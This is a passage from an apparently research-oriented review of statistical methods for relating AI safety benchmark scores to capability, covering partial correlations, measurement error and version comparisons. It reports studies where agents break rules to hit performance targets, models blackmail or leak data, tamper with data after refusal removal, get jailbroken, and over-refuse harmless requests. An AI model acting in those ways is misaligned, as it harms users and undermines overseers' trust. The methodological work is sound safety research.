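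The gap is about four times its standard error, so it remains after these checks. Models with higher capability scores therefore tended to be better at the job and, if anything, to behave worse in the fictional scenarios. A buyer who used one capability score to predict both would have mispredicted at least one of them.

But all the checks reuse the same 20 models, so they can't show whether other models would give the same results. Wang and colleagues did not run the customer-service tasks on the new models, so nobody has tested the gap on the enlarged panel. If capability's correlation with task success had stayed at 0.60, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.76 on the enlarged panel and 0.53 among the new models alone.

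### Older and newer models under one protocol

Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, which allows a cleaner comparison of older and newer models. The halves share no models, and neither has a narrow range of capability. For example, the newer half includes both Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They reduced their findings to nine statistics and set a criterion for each, such as being above zero or having an interval entirely below zero. Eight of the nine met their criteria in both halves.

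| Statistic | All 53 | Older 27 | Newer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within capability labels, minus agreement within safety labels | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Agreement within a capability label, minus agreement between capability labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Safety-to-capability pull | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Effect of a shared format, minus effect of a shared concept | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
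| Bias scores: agreement within a benchmark, minus agreement about the same group of people | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| BBQ accuracy: closeness to reasoning, minus closeness to bias | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair: closeness to knowledge, minus closeness to bias | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| OR-Bench: closeness to capability, minus closeness to over-refusal | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

Of these, the "safety-to-capability pull" is the most relevant to capability correlations. It is the average strength of the ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour labels' correlations with capability benchmarks, minus the average strength of their correlations with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The pull was 0.04 among older models and 0.06 among newer ones.

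There is no sign that the effect comes only from old, weak models. But it is small in both halves, and a difference of 0.02 between halves of this size is not meaningful.

The pull would also miss the kind of change that Wang and colleagues were looking for, because it ignores the sign of each correlation. If a benchmark's capability correlation went from −0.44 among older models to 0.44 among newer ones, its contribution to the pull would stay the same. Ignoring the sign also makes scores look more correlated than they are, especially in small groups of models. Unrelated scores have an average correlation strength of about 0.11 across 53 models and 0.16 across 27. This noise affects both averages in the subtraction, so it probably makes little difference to the pull.

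Only the statistic for OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark, missed its criterion. It was still clearly negative in both halves, but the intervals now included zero. Desai and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of models. Their explanation is convincing because the statistic is the highest of three comparisons, and noise tends to make the highest value too high, which here means too close to zero.

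The correlation between refusal and over-refusal was −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones. Newer models may be better at refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, but Desai and colleagues did not test the difference between the two correlations.

### Successive versions of the same product

Comparing a model with its own successor removes most differences between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) makes this comparison for nine product lines. Each agent faces 40 scenarios in which it is under pressure to meet a performance target and can meet it by breaking rules. A panel of AI judges rates the severity of any misconduct, and the main score is the share of runs with intentional violations.

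The violation rate fell in five product lines and rose in four. Only two of the nine changes were clearly larger than sampling error. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. Misconduct by the newer GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro models was clearly less serious on average. If greater capability reliably made agents safer or less safe in these scenarios, the nine rates should mostly have moved in the same direction.

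The order of the product lines changed much less than the rates did. Across the nine lines, the older and newer models' violation rates have a Spearman correlation of about 0.88. Claude Opus, GPT and GLM had the three lowest rates in both generations, even though GPT's rate more than tripled. A capability correlation depends only on ranks, so replacing every model with its successor could leave it almost the same even if some models became much more dangerous.

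*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight model releases from four families, tested in two phases. The attack success rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude from the earlier models to the later ones, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. But Claude models were the least harmful and Pixtral models the most harmful in both phases.

Other evidence points to clear progress. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares successive models only on tasks where both met its standards for completeness and capability, so a model is less likely to look safe because it is incompetent. Attacks compromised Qwen3.5-27B but not Qwen3.8-27B on 310 of the 812 combinations of task and agent software, and the reverse happened on only five. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the numbers were 227 and seven out of 719. Where both versions were vulnerable,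 attacks usually compromised the newer one in fewer runs, though the drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was small (93.6% to 89.0%).

These results are compatible with the rise in violations between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, because they involve different versions and different dangers. A developer can make a model better at resisting attackers without making it less likely to cheat to reach a target.

A better score may also have little to do with the model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00, but only because the companies' moderation filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. These scores are informative for someone who will use the same filtered service, but they would be misleading in a study of how capability affects a model's behaviour.

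### Larger panels and release date

In larger sets of models, newer ones often look safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot and found that newer models tended to have lower rates of safety violations (correlation −0.61). The trend was consistent for Claude and GPT models but weaker or uneven for Gemini and Qwen. Among 46 open models of known size, larger ones also tended to have fewer violations (correlation −0.36), although Llama models still had high rates at 70 billion parameters.

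A trend like this is very hard to distinguish from an effect of capability. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), capability correlated at 0.88 with release date across 757 models. If similar figures held in one panel, and capability and safety were related only through release date, their correlation would still be about 0.88 × 0.61, or 0.54. This is higher than the 0.34 for jailbreaks on the enlarged panel. A rise from 0.08 to 0.34 after adding newer models is therefore unsurprising, even if capability has no effect on safety.

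Two other recent panels also show weak relations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares GPQA scores with resistance to attacks from a public competition and describes the correlation as minimal, with an R² of 0.097. R² is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so this corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 in magnitude, close to the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found on their enlarged panel. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them, so correlations of this size may not mean that capability has begun to improve safety.

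### Planning a panel that will grow

Researchers who expect to add models should set the rules for including them before seeing any new safety scores. The second note by Wang and colleagues is a good example because it names the candidates and excludes models only for technical reasons. But no outside party recorded when they wrote it, so they call their results exploratory. Posting the note on a public registry would provide that record.

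The rules should include a minimum number of models. Zhu, for example, kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models. At that cut-off, even the benchmark with the fewest scores shared more than 100 models with each of the others, enough for a standard error below about 0.1.

A written prediction is most informative if it covers only the new models, because a prediction about the pooled panel is partly about results the researchers already have.

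Researchers should keep the old models in the panel. If they replace the old models, they can't tell whether a different result comes from adding the new ones or from losing the old ones. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers should save the full answers as well as the scores. They can then rescore those answers with a new judge or scoring rule after the models become unavailable.

Every model needs anchor scores from the same questions and settings. If the newest models score close to the maximum, researchers can add a harder anchor, as long as they also run the old models on it. The same applies to safety tests. When *AIR-BENCH Live* introduced new prompts, it also tested all 14 models on the 2024 version, with the same judge and scoring. Scores on English prompts averaged 0.06 lower on the new version. Without this comparison, a reader who compared new results with old published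 ones could have mistaken harder prompts for less safe models.

The analysis plan should state the change that the study is meant to detect, because the number of models needed depends on it. An 80% chance of detecting a change in correlation from −0.44 to 0.07 requires about 57 old models and 57 new ones, and more if many come from the same developers. Few safety studies have tested that many. A smaller study can still report the difference between the correlations with its interval, as Wang and colleagues did, which is more useful than reporting the two correlations separately.

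Finally, researchers should publish results for each batch of models as well as for the whole panel, because a pooled result can hide a decline. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), which studied models that interpret images, used the 132 oldest models to choose the five benchmarks, out of 14, that best represented the full set. As newer models were added to the panel, this choice stayed at or above the 99.9th percentile of all 2,002 possible sets of five. On the 55 newer models alone, it ranked at the 88th percentile.

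## Adjusting safety scores for capability

Two safety scores can rise together across a panel of models simply because capability raises both. For example, a model that follows instructions more accurately may do better on two otherwise unrelated tests. Researchers check for this with a partial correlation, which measures the association that remains between two scores after removing the part of each that the capability score predicts.

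### Computing a partial rank correlation

Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks:

1. They ranked the models on capability and on each of the two scores, giving tied models their average rank.
2. For each score, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's rank from its capability rank. The residual is the actual rank minus the predicted one.
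3. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Suppose 20 models are ranked on capability and safety without ties, with 20 as the highest rank, and the two sets of ranks correlate at 0.7. The average rank is 10.5, and the line that predicts safety rank from capability rank has a slope equal to the correlation. A model ranked 18 on capability therefore has a predicted safety rank of 10.5 + 0.7 × 7.5, or 15.75. If its actual safety rank is 12, its residual is −3.75, which means it ranks lower on safety than its capability predicts.

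Three ordinary correlations are enough to get almost the same result without calculating any residuals. With a and b for the two scores and c for capability,

$$\rho_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation that a and b would have if capability were their only link. The denominator adjusts for the smaller spread of the residuals. If two safety scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.22. With 20 models, the standard error is about 0.25, so the partial correlation is indistinguishable from zero, even though the original correlation looked fairly strong.

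Adjusting for capability can also strengthen a correlation. Suppose one safety score correlates with capability at 0.6, another correlates with it at −0.44, and the two scores are uncorrelated with each other. Their correlation after adjustment is 0.37. Among equally capable models, the two scores tend to rise together, but across all models this is offset because more capable models tend to score higher on the first and lower on the second.

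Small choices in the method can affect the result. The formula gives the Pearson correlation of the residuals, whereas Wang and colleagues ranked the residuals again before correlating them. On their 18 common models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks is 0.49 without the second ranking and 0.41 with it. For InjecAgent, the figures are 0.41 and 0.47, so R-Judge specificity has the stronger correlation without the second ranking and InjecAgent has the stronger one with it.

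A larger difference can come from assuming a straight line. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) relates a measure of diversity between two models to how much their failures coincide. The correlation was −0.269 without any adjustment. After adjustment for capability and for similarity of meaning, it depended on how capability entered the calculation:

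| Form of the capability controls | Partial rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.077 | −0.188 to 0.034 |
| Quadratic | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| Ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |

Of the three versions, only the linear one would make a reader doubt that any relation remains after adjusting for capability. The paper attributes the weaker linear estimate to a curved relation between capability and the other variables. Using ranks solves this problem if the curve always rises or always falls. Ranks don't help if the weakest and strongest models both score as safe, as could happen on AgentHarm, because a straight line through that pattern is nearly flat, so the adjustment removes almost nothing.

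### The adjusted results of the agent-safety audit

Wang and colleagues compared their safety scores with three outcomes from other tests, adjusting for each model's average score on MMLU and GPQA. The table gives the partial correlations, each based on 19 to 21 models.

| Safety score | Success at customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
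| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The first column tests whether the safety scores simply measure competence at agentic work. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at the customer-service tasks, and no safety score showed a detectable link to success after accounting for capability. This is the desired result, but the evidence is weak. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the interval ran from −0.62 to 0.41 for R-Judge specificity, from −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent and from −0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm. Any of the three could have a substantial relation with success that would go undetected in a panel of this size.

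The results in the middle column are no more reliable, and the R-Judge result depends on the metric. Across the 18 common models, avoiding blackmail and leaks has an adjusted correlation of 0.41 with R-Judge specificity and −0.46 with R-Judge recall. A researcher could use the same verdicts and adjustment to report either that models better at judging danger behave better or that they behave worse.

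Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance stands out, at 0.72. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the jailbreak residuals among the models 99,999 times, about one shuffle in 1,900 produced a correlation at least that strong. They ran nine such tests, but the result would still be notable after multiplying its probability by nine. However, the shuffling treats the 19 models as independent. Resampling developers instead gives much weaker evidence, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for the correlation.

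Adjusting for capability probably did little to produce this result. Capability correlated at only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance on the original panel, so the formula subtracts almost nothing.

A more basic limit is that both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues gave seven AI models neutral descriptions of the tests and asked what each measures, all seven put both in the category "harm blocking". However, the people who wrote the categories had already seen the results. Both tests also use judge models from OpenAI, which could make their scores agree a little more.

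The correlation of 0.72 is therefore good evidence that two tests of harmful compliance agree, as they should if both work, but it is not evidence of a general safety trait. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13, although the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero when developers are resampled.

Two further checks make two other explanations for the correlation less likely. Incompetence could have contributed, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, but replacing the AgentHarm score with each model's refusal rate only lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.67. Models that are reluctant to answer anything could also do well on both tests. But among the 17 models with both results, AgentHarm scores had almost no adjusted correlation (0.01) with willingness to answer harmless questions that look dangerous.

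### Models missing from the adjusted panel

The AgentHarm result applies only to models that could complete a test with software tools. Two models had no usable score. For one of them, Command R, the saved records do not show whether the model or its hosting service failed. The earlier bounding exercise showed that plausible scores for these two models could widen the interval enough to include zero.

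Adjusting for capability can correct for missing models if capability alone determines which ones are missing. Equally capable models then have the same chance of being in the panel, so comparing them is still fair. If selection also depends on the safety scores, adjusting for capability cannot correct for it.

Suppose two safety scores are normally distributed and unrelated to each other and to capability. If companies host only the half of models with the higher combined scores, the correlation among hosted models is about −0.47, for the same reason as in the simulated university admissions. Adjusting for capability doesn't change this correlation, because capability plays no part in it. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the adjustment had confirmed a real trade-off.

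### When adjustment removes real safety

An adjusted score shows which models are safer than their capability predicts, but people choosing a model usually want to know which one is safer. In the panel of 20, one model ranked 18th on capability and 12th on safety. Its predicted safety rank was 15.75, so its residual was −3.75. Another model ranked 3rd on capability and 8th on safety. Its predicted safety rank was 5.25, so its residual was 2.75. The less capable model ranks higher after adjustment, although its safety score is lower.

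Whether that is a mistake depends on why capability and safety are related, as it does with an unadjusted ranking. The first model is the safer choice if capability makes models behave more safely, but it may not be if capability only helps them understand the test. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the data cannot show which ranking to use.

Sometimes capability is part of what people mean by safety. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) defines a safe action as one that accomplishes what the user intended (competence), stays within the authority the agent was given (restraint), and isn't the result of an attacker's control (resistance). By this definition, an agent that carelessly deletes the wrong files has acted unsafely, and an adjustment that removes competence removes one of the three conditions. A researcher who only wants to study resistance to attackers could reasonably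 remove competence, but should then call the result resistance rather than safety.

Adjusting for capability can also remove the effect of developers' safety work. If safety effort correlates at 0.7 with capability, perhaps because well-funded developers can afford both, the adjustment removes 49% of the variation in effort. A careful developer of strong models then gets little credit for its safety work, because most of the benefit is counted as an effect of capability.

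Adding release date as a second control raises a similar difficulty, because release date and capability are hard to separate in a small panel. Their correlation is 0.88 in the panel of 757 models described earlier, and a correlation that high makes the standard error of capability's estimated effect about twice what it would be if the two were unrelated.

### Noisy anchors leave some confounding behind

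Even when capability is a confounder, researchers can remove only the part of it that their anchors measure. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, so the two have a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of only 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33, which is still statistically significant. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat.

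The same happens with capability. Suppose that two safety scores each have a true correlation of 0.7 with capability and no other connection, so that their correlation with each other is 0.49. With a perfect anchor, the partial correlation is zero. With an anchor of reliability 0.8, each score's observed correlation with capability falls to 0.7 × √0.8, or 0.63, and the partial correlation becomes

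$$\frac{0.49 - 0.7^2\times 0.8}{1-0.7^2\times 0.8} = \frac{0.098}{0.608} \approx 0.16$$

Testing more models does not help, because the estimates converge on 0.16. With 20 models, 0.16 is smaller than the standard error and may go unnoticed. On a leaderboard of several thousand models, it would be many times the standard error, and a researcher would confidently report a link that does not exist. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often such false positives occur when the usual test should produce them 5% of the time.

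| Sample size | Correlation of the confounder with each variable | False positives, reliability 0.8 | False positives, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The anchors that Wang and colleagues measured have split-half reliabilities of about 0.96 and 0.97. In the example, reliabilities that high would leave a partial correlation of only about 0.03. Wang and colleagues at first used published scores, which were inconsistent and could leave a considerably larger partial correlation.

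Reliable anchors can still miss relevant abilities. MMLU and GPQA do not test planning or the use of software tools, which could affect all the agent-safety scores. If the ability that drives two safety scores correlates at only 0.8 with the anchors, the partial correlation in the example is about 0.26, however precise the MMLU scores are. Wang and colleagues tried adding a test of tool use, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, but found that it rewarded strict command syntax.

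An ability that the anchor scores don't measure could not easily explain all of the strongest result, the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. To produce that correlation by itself, the ability would need to correlate at about 0.85 with each of the two among models with equal anchor scores. It would need to correlate at only about 0.41 with each to produce a correlation of 0.17, the bottom of the interval.

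Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate relations between the underlying quantities and treat measurement error as a separate part of each score. In a simple case, this means dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the reliability before computing the partial correlation. In the example, 0.63/√0.8 recovers the true 0.7, and the partial correlation is zero again. The method needs a trustworthy estimate of reliability and often a surprisingly large sample. With 20 models, it may be more practical to repeat the adjustment under several assumed reliabilities and see at which value the result disappears.

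The method for computing the capability score can also allow for error in the benchmark scores. Kearns contrasts PCA with latent factor models, which give each benchmark its own error term. PCA has no such term, so its components absorb some of the noise in the scores.

### Removing the first principal component

Instead of choosing one or two anchors, researchers could find the first principal component of a large set of tests and remove the part of each benchmark that it predicts. Desai and colleagues propose this as future work, acknowledging that their comparisons between concepts do not account for a dominant dimension of general ability. They haven't done it yet, so nobody knows how much of the overlap between their ethics and capability benchmarks would remain.

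The component would cover more abilities than MMLU and GPQA do, but the choice of tests matters a great deal. Of the 56 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues collected, 39 are safety benchmarks. A component computed from all 56 could include differences in safety or question format, and researchers would then remove those differences along with capability. Using only capability tests, as Ren and colleagues did for their capability score, avoids most of this risk.

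In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's ability separately on eight safety benchmarks. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find the main dimensions along which the models differed. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

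Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusal, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests. Someone who assumed that the largest dimension of a set of safety tests was capability, and removed it, could therefore remove much of the difference between strict and permissive models. Removing one component would also leave other shared dimensions in place, so any remaining correlation between two benchmarks may not reflect anything specific to them.

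The meaning of the first component of capability tests is also disputed. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on almost everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Either world would produce a large first component. Epoch AI takes the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

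If the contingent version is right, the first component partly measures how much work a developer puts into everything, possibly including safety. Removing it would then also remove some of the effect of safety work, as adjusting for an anchor can.

### Matching models of similar capability

Matching compares the safety scores of models with nearly equal capability scores, so it does not assume a linear relationship between the two. In the enlarged panel that Wang and colleagues tested, models more than 0.4 standard deviations above average on capability scored from 0.01 to 1.00 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and from 0.45 to 0.99 on resisting jailbreaks. This group covers a broad range of capability, but its safety scores vary so much that capability clearly does not determine either one.

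*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models whose capability scores all lie between 0.86 and 0.92, but whose scores for withstanding repeated attacks range from 0.15 to 0.52. The contrast is suggestive at best, because 13 of the 70 values behind it are estimates and the rest come from tests with different procedures. The capability scores may also be close together partly because the tests are too easy to separate the models, in which case the models differ more in capability than their scores show.

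Models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) broke down the results of 3,811 models on five benchmarks into 100 skills. They point out that two models with 63% and 65% on a mathematics test may differ considerably in algebra and geometry. If a safety test depends on one skill, such as following a long document, models with the same overall score may differ in that skill.

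Noise also causes problems here. Suppose that small models average 60 on an anchor and large models average 80, and that the anchor has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. If a researcher matches a small model and a large one that both score 70, the best estimate of the small model's true level is 68, because its score was probably lucky, and the best estimate for the large model is 72. The two models probably differ in capability even though their scores are equal.

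### Comparing versions of one model

Comparing two versions of one base model, with and without some safety training, removes most differences in developer, size and age. *When No Benchmark Exists* uses such pairs to check a scoring tool. It takes Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes and compares each with an "abliterated" version, altered internally to remove its tendency to refuse. Each version went through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times.

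At every model size, with suitable judge and questioner models, a randomly chosen run of the original version scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated version at least 89% of the time. The two versions should have roughly the same knowledge, so capability is unlikely to explain the difference. The test shows that the tool can detect a large, deliberate change in refusals, but not that it can rank two ordinary models correctly.

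Removing refusals can reduce some kinds of misbehaviour. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) gave models software tools and tested them in scenarios involving wrongdoing. After abliteration, the rate of stealing or tampering with data fell by 46% for a Gemma model and 22% for a Mistral model, but misalignment rates rose by 40% for a Llama model and 22% for a Qwen coding model. A result from comparing two versions of one model may therefore not apply to other model families.

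Safety training can also change capability, so researchers still need to measure capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models with and without alignment data in their initial training. The models trained with the data behaved better, but their average score on capability tests was 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Scores on MMLU and on a test of following instructions were about the same. Higher capability is therefore unlikely to explain the better behavior.

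Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* to study harm from training. They further trained each of eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code, that can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control version on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the prompts nor further training alone can explain the increases in the other versions.

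They also tested every version on science questions, mathematics problems and instruction following, and flagged a result if capability fell by more than five percentage points while misbehaviour rose. Two of the eight models exceeded that limit on average. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misbehaviour, so some of that rise may be lost competence. Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points but had only a moderate rise. Across the eight models, the Spearman correlation between change in capability and rise in misbehaviour is about −0.26, which is weak and, with so few models, is little evidence for or against a relationship.

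The flag misses some problems. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, which became more common in every model, so the later scores come from a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of answers. They also trained each combination only once, and another run could have given a different result.

Another design compares each model with itself across languages, without retraining it. *XL-SafetyBench* tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, leaving only how unusually well or badly each model did in each language. The correlation shrank to −0.03.

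Most of the original relation therefore came from differences between models or between languages, not from models being safer in the languages where their ability was unusually strong. The margin of error is about ±0.2 if the combinations are independent. The averages also account for much of the variation in MMLU, and noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of capability.

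Comparing a model with and without a safety technique is the most convincing way to find out what the technique does. But this cannot show which of two developers' models is safer, and outsiders rarely have access to a leading model from before its safety training, so comparisons across models are still needed.

### Adjustment as a norm or as part of the benchmark

All these methods work only if people keep using them, and Ren and colleagues doubt that they will because of what happened in image recognition. They think that once a safety score that rises with capability becomes popular, developers are under strong pressure to raise it in the easiest way, by making the model more capable. If the control is part of the scoring rule, as in RMS calibration error, nobody has to apply it separately.

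Their own paper gives a counterexample. They say that researchers who work on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data commonly compare methods on the same model. So norms can last, perhaps more easily among researchers who compare techniques than among companies that advertise products. One image-recognition example and one counterexample are not enough to show which outcome is typical.

A stronger practical argument for built-in controls is that an adjusted score depends on the whole panel. Adding other models can change a model's residual even if its own answers stay the same. A company publishing its results can calculate an RMS calibration error from its own model alone, but not a residual.

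A benchmark can be designed to score two quantities separately, but they may still be correlated across models. MASK's honesty scores, for example, still had a correlation of −0.60 with training compute. Low correlations also need rechecking on new sets of models, because the estimates can be imprecise. The correlation between RMS calibration and accuracy on MMLU was 0.201, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.20 to 0.55 if all 26 chat models were included.
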